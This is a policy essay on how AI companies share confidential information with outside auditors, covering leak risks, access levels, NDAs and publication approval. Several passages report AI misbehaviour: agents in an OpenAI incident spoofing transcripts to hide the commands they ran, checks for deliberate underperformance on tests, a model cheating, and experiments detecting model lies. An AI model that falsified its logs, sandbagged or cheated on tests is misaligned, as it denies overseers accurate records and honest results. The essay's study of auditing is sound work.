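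Companies also worry about being compared with each other. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Shlegeris argues that if an assessor relies on private facts it can't publish, making companies easy to compare gives each of them more to lose by sharing those facts. A company that opens its files may help produce a ranking that its competitors can advertise. Shlegeris classifies METR's four-company report as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. That addresses the advertising problem, but METR's staff still know more about how the four companies compare than any of the companies do.

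#### Facts that reveal more together

An auditor's request can bring together facts that few employees have seen in one place. Suppose that ten facts are each known to a random half of a company's 1,000 staff. Since 500 people know each fact, none of them is compartmentalised by any sensible definition, but the expected number of employees who know all ten is 1,000 × 0.5^10, or about one. If the ten facts together would let a competitor reconstruct a training method, an auditor with a summary of all ten holds something close to a compartmentalised secret.

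Engineers who know one such fact are likely to know the next, so knowledge isn't random and the true number would be higher than one. The company can check by counting the people who could open all ten source documents, and the leak model should use that count instead of the 500. It may be far smaller than the number of people who could open any one of the documents.

Hurel and colleagues similarly warn that types of model access that look low-risk can still enable more serious attacks. A model's name or an address on the company's network is of little use alone, but it may help an intruder work out where to look next.

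#### Different controls on employees and outsiders

There is little reason beyond convenience to assume that outsiders and employees leak at the same rate. An employee works on a laptop the company manages, inside a network it monitors, and may lose a job and a lot of stock by leaking. An outsider may read the same document on a personal machine that the company cannot inspect. On the other hand, an auditor who gains a reputation for leaking will soon have no clients, and a small team that handles secrets for a living may be more careful than the average engineer. Hagen notes a similar distinction in government between professional secret-keepers and political operatives who talk too freely.

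A company can close some of the gap by imposing its own controls. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors work in secure rooms modelled on those governments use for classified material, or on locked-down laptops that connect only to the company's research system. Both would limit outsiders to reading a screen and typing on a keyboard. These controls, like Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network, protect a model's weights much better than they protect ideas.

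### Leaks on record

The most systematic list of what can go wrong comes from Hurel and colleagues, who worked with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They sort the risks of outside access into seven categories:

- Model theft, in which someone gets a working copy of a model, by taking its weights or by training an imitation on its outputs.
- Capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how a company trained a model to build a similar one.
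- Model manipulation, in which someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safety controls.
- Accidental exposure through human or technical error.
- Credential compromise, in which an intruder uses an authorised person's login.
- Access persistence, in which an outsider's access stays open after the work ends and someone exploits it.

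In a list of threats drawn from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, is a possible outcome of the other threats. Manipulating or jailbreaking a model requires access to it, so an auditor who receives only documents can't do either. For documents, the main concerns are capability reconstruction, accidents, stolen logins and folders that nobody remembered to close. Because the list comes from consultation and some of the threats are hypothetical, it is a guide to what to check and doesn't show how often each threat occurs.

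Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the real cases illustrating these risks are unrelated to auditing. In 2025, US prosecutors brought expanded charges against a former Google employee for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. They alleged that he had taken information about the hardware and software of the supercomputing data centres where Google trains AI models. This was an insider case, of the kind that P represents, so it would count just as much if Google had never let in an auditor.

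The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is a closer parallel to an audit. In February 2023 the company gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection, and class it as accidental exposure. Meta didn't intend the leak, but somebody presumably uploaded the files on purpose. The researchers weren't auditing Meta's claims, and they had received copies that Meta couldn't recall, whereas an auditor who studies a model on the company's own machines has no copy to pass on.

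Business Insider reported another exposure in July 2025, when a contractor working for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it. Hurel and colleagues file the case under access persistence, but they describe it as a misconfiguration, which fits better under accidental exposure. A small auditor could make the same mistake with a shared drive, without any theft or disloyalty.

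In 2026, unauthorised people used Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor. The case is better evidence of the danger of giving outsiders a working login than of the danger of briefing them on training methods or incidents.

Of these four cases, one involved an employee, one involved approved researchers and two involved contractors. None was a leak by an auditor, but that is weak evidence that auditors are safe, because there have been so few auditors. Even if auditors had held AI companies' secrets for 100 person-years without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per person per year at the 95% confidence level, which is 60 times the illustrative 0.05%.

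A company can roughly estimate the leak rate among its own staff by dividing the number of leaks it has traced by the number of people who knew the secrets and by the years they knew them. Three leaks in two years among 2,000 people with access would give a rate of 0.075% per person per year. The true rate would be higher, since the company can't count leaks it never noticed.

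## Choosing what to show an auditor and by what means

A company can often reduce both the likelihood and the cost of a leak by showing the auditor less. It can also show the same material in a form the auditor can't take away. How much it can limit the auditor's access depends on what the auditor has to check.

### Working back from the claim

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring covers everything its AI agents do on its own systems. An auditor could check this by comparing the number of agent sessions the company's servers ran last month with the number the monitor received. If the two totals come from separate systems and agree, the claim probably holds for that month. The totals are better to share than the monitoring code, which would be valuable to an attacker and wouldn't reveal activity that never reached the monitor.

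The auditor can treat many other claims this way. It states the claim in a testable form, asks which record would differ if the claim were false, and looks for the least sensitive version of that record. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access their task needs, and that developers build systems that make it hard to extract more.

The claim can become too narrow to matter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. A developer may have internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and in-house tools with more permissions than the public product. Readers can learn little about any of these from a clean result for the flagship model. A new tool or a looser filter can also make a finding out of date within days. The claim should therefore specify the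 models and dates it covers, and the auditor needs the freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

If a company refuses without adequate justification to share what the auditor asks for, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide. This works best if the two sides agree beforehand what the auditor will conclude from each missing item. Otherwise the company may see the inference as a punishment, and an auditor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to draw it.

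### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor needs to see also depends on how sure the audit's readers need to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an audit could in principle reach a high level while finding that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
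|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with its reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; attestations about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; full safety arguments; past incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
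| AAL-3, high | All models in full; training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware; sites, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

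Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. The uses they envision for AAL-4 include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

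For confidentiality, the biggest change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's statements, while an auditor at AAL-2 draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it gathers itself, so the company has to give it access to logs. Real engagements don't fit neatly into one level. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, it read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is deeper access than AAL-1 involves. But its staff spent six days on the premises, rather than the months required for AAL-2, and they kept to seven agreed questions and a period that OpenAI had defined.

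### Three levels of access and their risks

A second scale describes what a company provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels, which Hurel and colleagues adopted for their RUSI report:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, and gets basic documentation.
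- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune the model. It also gets more detail on training methods and safeguards.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can inspect the weights, the architecture, the training data and the company's own findings.

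Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or a release decision that depends on the result. They think existing safeguards can probably handle the added security risk. They also reason that, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. But companies have mostly volunteered for narrow access, which is weak evidence of whether they would gain from wider access.

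Both scales have the weakness of bundling access to the model with information about the company. An auditor checking how a company trained a model may need AL3 information but no more than AL1 access. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was roughly like this, with unredacted documents and staff interviews but no inspection of the weights. Under a contract that specifies only "AL2", such an auditor could receive probabilities it has no use for and be denied a log it needs.

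Hurel and colleagues also built an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of their risk categories. A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. Some of the ratings are:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Getting round safety controls | Accidental exposure |
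|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider access that lets someone change a model's internals the riskiest overall, because it allows direct tampering with the model. For an auditor who only reads documents, the last two rows matter most. Test results are less sensitive than training data, but an attacker can use them to find weak defences.

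Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project and would have to grant this sort of access, although evaluators also took part in the workshops. The matrix has no column for what an audit gains from each kind of access. It also gives training data the same rating whether an auditor views it on the company's screen or takes away a copy.

### What the EU code requires

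Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to give meaning to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act for companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to Hurel and colleagues, its signatories promise outside evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, but commit to giving them access to internal components and to versions without safety mitigations only "where appropriate".

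According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" in the code can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they expect the standards to change. On that reading, a signatory could offer only queries and basic documentation and still call this best practice. The code doesn't specify which kind of access each claim requires, so an auditor can cite it to support a request but not to settle a dispute over a particular log.

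Companies and auditors can also disagree about how long an evaluation should last. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluation periods in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A longer period takes up staff time and may delay a launch, but it reveals few additional secrets, so a company worried about leaks could offer more days instead of deeper access.

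### Trading access for queries and computing power

Whether such trades work depends on the question, and there is now some experimental evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with small neural networks trained to perform three audit tasks. They varied how much of the target model each network had access to, how many queries it could make, and its size, which was their measure of computing power.

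In the first task, the simulated auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Seeing more of the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor's network was fairly large. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can see without access to its internals.

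In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. Scores rose as the auditor saw more of the model, including the layer closest to the input.

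The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie more access made the result worse.

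A company could use these results to argue for disclosing one layer instead of the whole model, and an auditor could use them to ask for more queries where a company won't disclose any layers. Neither should rely on the exact numbers, because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers and the value of access in the third varied a good deal between models. Goyal and colleagues studied access to models and left documents and logs to future work.

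### Five means of disclosure

Once the two sides agree on what the auditor needs to know, they have to decide how it will find out. The means below are listed from least to most revealing.

#### An attestation

METR's assurance checklist is the best-documented attestation in this field. METR listed assumptions that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 would depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant dangerous capability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests at any point in training. Others concerned METR's access, such as whether it could see the model's raw reasoning. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5.

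The most useful item in the attestation may be the catch-all, which states that the company knows of nothing it hasn't shared that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. If the company stays silent about something essential that the auditor didn't think to ask about, this item makes the attestation false rather than just misleading.

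A company can reveal a great deal by answering "no" to a checklist item, though a "yes" reveals almost nothing. One item is that the model doesn't do an especially large amount of computation between one visible word and the next. A company that can't confirm this has told the auditor something about an unreleased architecture. METR didn't publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

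The auditor can verify very little from an attestation alone. A company could mislead the auditor by choosing a signatory who doesn't know the facts, or by interpreting a word such as "known" narrowly. An attestation is more useful if it describes the check behind it, because "we searched all the records on 3 March and found none" can be proved wrong later, while "we are not aware of any" is very hard to disprove.

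#### A written answer

An answer in the company's own words reveals more than a confirmation does, and anyone who receives it can forward it, but it also gives the auditor something to test. After reading the checklist answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and how it calculated the growth in effective computing power from one model to the next. Anthropic first sent a little information about how it calculated that growth. Later it explained how it estimated compute multipliers and said whether the model's final score on a coding benchmark fitted a projection from early in reinforcement learning.

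METR could compare these answers with each other and with public results, but it couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power. Written answers usually have this limit. A company can also give an answer that is true but misleading, such as an average that hides one bad month. An auditor can make this harder by asking for the numerator and denominator separately.

#### An interview

Interviews are less predictable for both sides. An engineer may mention something the company never meant to share, or correct a mistake in its written answer. As a cross-check, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, and Anthropic put out an open call on its internal chat for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could also contact these and other employees privately.

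By the time METR published, it had managed one such interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. If one in 20 relevant staff knows about a problem, one randomly chosen interview has a 5% chance of reaching someone who knows, and 20 have a 64% chance. If a third of them know, five interviews have an 87% chance. These figures assume that people who know will speak up, which is less likely if the company picks the interviewees, coaches them or sends a lawyer to sit in.

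#### A document on the company's premises or devices

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored company laptops or work under supervision on site. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, escorts, and logs of which files the auditor opens. Like other controls on copying, these measures protect long, detailed material much better than a short secret.

A document gives the auditor context that an answer leaves out, including who wrote it, when, and for whom. Documents that existed before the audit are the most useful, because their authors weren't writing to persuade an auditor. Anthropic gave METR the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds, along with a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team.

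A company can mislead an auditor through its choice of which records to share. METR's staff planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but ended up visiting three times. The second visit was partly to clear up how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. The third came after METR complained that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of transcripts. There is no suggestion that OpenAI was hiding anything, but the case shows how much an auditor depends on whoever gathers the data.

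Even a complete set of records may contain false entries. The agents in that incident found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some spoofing of this kind, all of it small in scale. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to ask whether the agents could have edited the logs, as well as whether the company did.

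In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site work for its security but thought it was not feasible for now, mainly because governments might suspect foreign evaluators of spying. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. METR's first visit to OpenAI began 16 days after the end of the period it was investigating, so a voluntary visit can happen quickly when the company wants one.

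#### A copy

An auditor with its own copy of the evidence can run any analysis without the company watching, and can return to the evidence a year later. The company can still supply an incomplete or altered copy, but this is riskier because the auditor can compare the copy with whatever comes out afterwards. However, a weakness in the auditor's security could expose the whole file until the auditor deletes it, and the company can't easily confirm the deletion. Auditors can check most claims without their own copy. Providing one makes most sense when the material will soon be public or the auditor has good reason to fear that the company will change the original.

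### Dividing people and sealing data

A company can also limit which of the auditor's staff see sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a clean team from company mergers. Before a merger, a few people may study a rival's prices on condition that they take no part in setting their own company's prices. An auditor could likewise let two people read about a training method and keep them off audits of competing companies until the method is out of date. This is hard for a small auditor, which may have only two people who understand the subject. Staff who haven't read the material also have to accept a conclusion they can't check.

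A developer could go further by dividing an audit among several organisations. One might examine training records while another examines monitoring, so that neither learns enough to rebuild the whole. But each extra auditor gives thieves another place to break into. If each auditor has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, the invented figure from the leak model, there is a 5.9% chance that at least one of three is broken into. If each holds a third of the material, the expected share stolen is still 2%. Dividing the audit helps only if the parts are worth less separately than together, or if it keeps each part with people who are better at guarding it.

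Dividing an audit can also separate facts that an auditor needs to connect, just as compartmentalizing information can among a company's own staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate the work and take responsibility for it. That person needs to know enough about each part to notice how the facts connect, which reduces the secrecy gained by dividing the audit.

#### Secure enclaves

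A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that runs a program while keeping the program's data hidden even from the machine's operator. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its test. The chip produces a signed record of the program it is running. Before releasing the keys, both sides can check this record to confirm that the program is the one they agreed on. Only the agreed result comes out, so in principle neither side sees what the other sent in.

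OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in production. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reviews a proof of concept that could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves also require everybody to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to keep a model's contents private, but in March 2025 they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

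An enclave can prove that a certain program ran on certain data, but it can't prove that the company put in the right data, and bigger chips won't change that. If the company leaves out a faulty week of training, the program will correctly report that it found no fault. Recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each log on the day it is created would help, because any later change to the log would change its fingerprint.

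Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share, and passing only its summary or analysis to the auditor. This could work for questions with a short answer. METR had to delegate much of its reading at OpenAI to AI agents and said they were often unreliable. Its staff could open the transcripts to check the agents' work, which they couldn't have done with only a summary.

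### What the auditor needs to hide

Monitoring the auditor creates another problem, because the auditor may also have information to protect. Bucknall and colleagues describe this with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the two have what Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem.

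An evaluator keeps its test questions in P_E mainly so that the owner can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. But the owner wants to confirm that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way is to watch what the evaluator types.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to defeat it. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked when no test was under way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company couldn't have done this so precisely if it had known less about the test. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and it runs the model for them.

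Most outside testing still goes through the company's own servers, where the company could record every question. Some companies offer not to retain the data, but the evaluator cannot confirm that they don't. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Auditors have some reason to tell companies more about how they test. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give much of that help without seeing the tests, by telling the evaluator more about the model. The company gives up some secrecy this way, and the evaluator may waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but the evaluator's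 result stays independent.

An auditor who reviews documents also needs to keep some of its tests hidden. If it tells a company days in advance which 100 records it will read, staff have time to edit them, so it should draw the sample only after the company has finalized the full set. A log of every file the auditor opens is useful after a leak, but it also shows the company what the auditor is investigating. The company could leave the log with a security officer who isn't involved in responding to the auditor, and open it only if there is an incident.

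### One claim at three depths

Suppose a company claims that no reward in its reinforcement learning depended on the model's chain of thought. An auditor could check this at several levels of depth, each requiring the company to disclose more confidential information than the last.

At the shallowest level of disclosure, the company signs an attestation. METR's checklist contained the statements such an attestation needs, including that the developer had not directly optimised the model's reasoning to be legible or to win human approval, and that the model had received no penalty for reasoning about deception, scheming or cheating. Signing reveals almost nothing about how the company trains its models. But it tells the auditor only what the company believes, which may be wrong. When METR asked Anthropic for details, Anthropic found that its first answer on this subject was mistaken.

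At the second depth, an auditor sits at a company computer and reads a random sample of the reward code's inputs. The auditor only needs to know whether those inputs contained reasoning, so the company can mask everything else, including the tasks, which may be commercially sensitive. The auditor then picks a few records for the company to unmask, to show that the masks aren't also hiding reasoning.

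The sample has to be large enough for the error. If a share r of episodes is faulty, the number n needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record comes from setting (1 − r)^n to 5%. For the errors that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, the results are:

| Error | Share of episodes | Random records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | About 200 |
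| An earlier Anthropic error | Under 0.01% | At least 30,000 |

One person can read 200 masked records in a day or two. 30,000 are too many to read carefully, but a program can search all of them for reasoning text. The auditor could write the program, and the company could run it and share only the count of matches. To test the search, the auditor could have staff plant reasoning in 50 records of a separate copy and see how many the program finds. This depth of access settles whether the reward code received the chain of thought, and it exposes very little about the company's methods.

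To determine whether the exposure changed the model, an auditor needs the third depth of access, which includes the training data, the reward code and the models themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. An auditor with all this would learn much of what a competitor would want to know, so a company should expect to provide this access on its own machines and to a very small team.

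Before going that far, the auditor can check whether the effect could matter. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case about GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader punished a mention of power in about one training episode in 67,000. That would be one or two episodes in a training run of 100,000, or about 150 in a run of ten million. OpenAI withheld the real total, but it could have told an auditor in confidence just that the total was below a certain number. If that number was low enough, the auditor would not have needed access to the training data.

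## Confidentiality agreements and the right to publish

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that binds an auditor to keep specified information secret. For example, an auditor who learned in confidence that OpenAI's total training was below a certain number could publish a conclusion based on that information only if the agreement allowed it. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these agreements.

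OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes three illustrative excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that test models before release. The excerpts seem to come from more than one template, since two call the outside party "Supplier" and the third calls it "Receiving Party". The third is more generous in several places, so an auditor needs to check which version it has been offered.

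### What counts as confidential

The Supplier excerpts define confidential information broadly, as anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the auditor receives or gains access to through the work. OpenAI doesn't have to label the information as confidential, so the definition covers casual remarks as well as documents.

The definition also covers the auditor's own work product, such as test scores, notes and the draft report. If an auditor writes "we think this model is dangerous", that sentence is OpenAI's confidential information, even if it contains no fact that came from OpenAI.

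The terms of the agreement are usually confidential too. Without permission, the auditor can't tell readers that the company had the power to block its report, which a careful reader would want to know early on. OpenAI has sometimes allowed auditors to disclose such terms. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes that METR was unusually open about its non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's legal review. It is safer to put that permission in the contract, because the auditor will need it most when it is in dispute with the company.

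The excerpt also makes "Non-Public Models" and their outputs confidential. These are any versions or snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed date of publication. Suppose an auditor tests three versions in March: an early snapshot, a version without safety training, and the version that OpenAI launches in May. If the auditor proposes to publish in June, only the launched version is no longer a Non-Public Model. Results from the other two remain confidential, even if the version without safety training produced the most alarming finding.

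The definition excludes information that is already public, that the auditor can show it already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. The third excerpt also excludes anything the auditor's staff developed independently, if those staff had no access to OpenAI's information. This could protect an auditor that does its own research, but only if some of its researchers have had no access to the company's files, so it wouldn't help a team of four who have all read them.

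### Permitted uses

The auditor may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. If it learns there that a certain training set-up hides misbehaviour, it may not rely on that knowledge when planning an audit of Google, even if its questions wouldn't reveal it. This rule is hard to obey, because people can't unlearn things, and almost impossible to enforce.

Some commercial contracts solve this with a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they remember, provided they didn't deliberately memorise it. An AI company has good reason to refuse such a clause, because some of its most valuable secrets are short enough to remember. Both sides might accept a narrower version that lets the auditor reuse what it learns about safety failures and test design, but still bans it from reusing methods that make models more capable.

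A separate clause lets the auditor use its work product for research, academic publication and teaching. The use must not be commercial or disclose confidential information, and OpenAI must approve it in writing. Under the excerpt's wording, the auditor "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work product in at least some cases. The excerpt doesn't define "commercial". For-profit auditors that build a test for OpenAI and later sell it to other customers might be in breach, so they should list the tools they bring and keep ownership of them.

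### Who may be told

The auditor agrees "not to disclose it to others", and the excerpts don't list anyone the auditor may still tell. Many non-disclosure agreements let the recipient tell employees, lawyers and advisers who need to know and who accept similar duties. An auditor should get a written list of the people it may tell and check that the list includes any contractors, since METR's team at OpenAI included a contractor. The exception for lawyers matters most, because an auditor who is unsure whether it may publish a sentence can't get useful advice without showing a lawyer the sentence.

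Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, company executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A dispute in Britain shows why the list of recipients should be settled early. Anthropic had removed confidential material from a report METR published on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

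Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the case against publication did not apply to confidential disclosure to a committee, and asked for a private copy by 11 December. He has a point, since White's stated reason concerns rivals, and the committee is not one. But the document could leak through the committee's members, staff or computers, so Anthropic could reasonably ask how they would protect it. A contract could have settled in advance which public bodies may see a full report and on what conditions.

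### How long the duty lasts

In the third excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The two years run separately for each item. If an auditor learns one fact in March 2026 and another in June, the duty ends in March 2028 for the first and June 2028 for the second. The auditor therefore needs a dated record of what it learned.

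The trade secret exception may cover most of the information that matters. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method clearly fits. A record of a model lying to its testers is a harder case, because a company could argue that rivals would learn from it. The excerpt doesn't specify who decides what counts as a trade secret, so an auditor that publishes after two years does so at its own risk. When the work ends, the company could reduce that uncertainty by listing the items it considers trade secrets and a date for reviewing each one.

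A two-year delay also makes a finding about a model's safety mostly of historical interest, because the industry changes quickly. The method behind o1, for example, went from a secret project at OpenAI to a rival's published model in about 14 months.

### Who approves publication

Under the Supplier excerpt, the auditor must submit any publication based on its work product to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The third excerpt, however, lets a researcher publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version OpenAI has released to the public.

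Approval is the strictest of three rules that a contract could use.

| Rule | What the company can do | If the company doesn't reply | What the auditor can't publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company approval | Refuse the whole report for any reason | Nothing appears | Anything the company won't approve |
| Review limited to confidentiality and accuracy | Remove confidential facts and point out errors | The auditor can publish after a deadline, if the contract sets one | Confidential facts, and conclusions if the contract treats them as confidential |
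| Advance notice only | Read the report early, object and prepare a response | The auditor publishes on the agreed date | Confidential facts, which the general duty of secrecy still covers |

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it tries to enable publication that advances understanding of safety. Checking confidentiality and accuracy is sensible, because an outsider may misread a log or not realise that a seemingly minor technical detail would help a competitor. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline. As worded, it lets OpenAI refuse an accurate report that reveals no secrets, or never respond. A company that intends to check only confidentiality and accuracy would lose little by writing that limit into the contract.

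A company's limited right to review an auditor's report can become a veto if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough. For example, a company that may remove only confidential facts can still remove the auditor's conclusions if the contract makes the auditor's work product confidential. OpenAI had a similar power over METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. To prevent this, the contract has to state that the auditor's overall conclusions are not confidential, even if the evidence for them is.

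Accuracy review has a similar weakness. If the auditor calls a risk moderate and the company thinks it is low, the company may describe their disagreement as a factual error. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct mistakes without undue influence on the conclusions. This could be done by requiring the auditor to consider each correction and print the company's objection if the two still disagree. OpenAI did something comparable as the company under review when outside experts assessed its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

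Advance notice works well for research on public models, where the researcher holds few secrets. It is riskier for the company when an auditor has deep access, because the company must rely on the auditor to recognise every secret in the draft. If they disagree, the company can go to court before the notice period ends to try to stop publication, but both sides would probably prefer a less expensive way to settle the question.

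#### Can a company bury a bad result?

One objection to company approval is that it lets a company suppress findings it doesn't like. The company may never need to refuse approval, because an auditor who knows that a harsh paragraph could delay the whole report has a reason to soften it first.

OpenAI cites METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, all published after OpenAI reviewed them. METR also published an unflattering finding about how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But published reports can't show how many others stalled. Hagen found the same problem in estimating leak rates from secrets that had become public.

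There is better evidence about limited review. In November 2026, METR published a partly dissenting view of one of Anthropic's risk reports, while Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company trying to suppress awkward findings would have suppressed that one first, but it appears in bold in METR's summary. This evidence comes from only one auditor and one company, and METR is well known enough that silencing it would have hurt the company.

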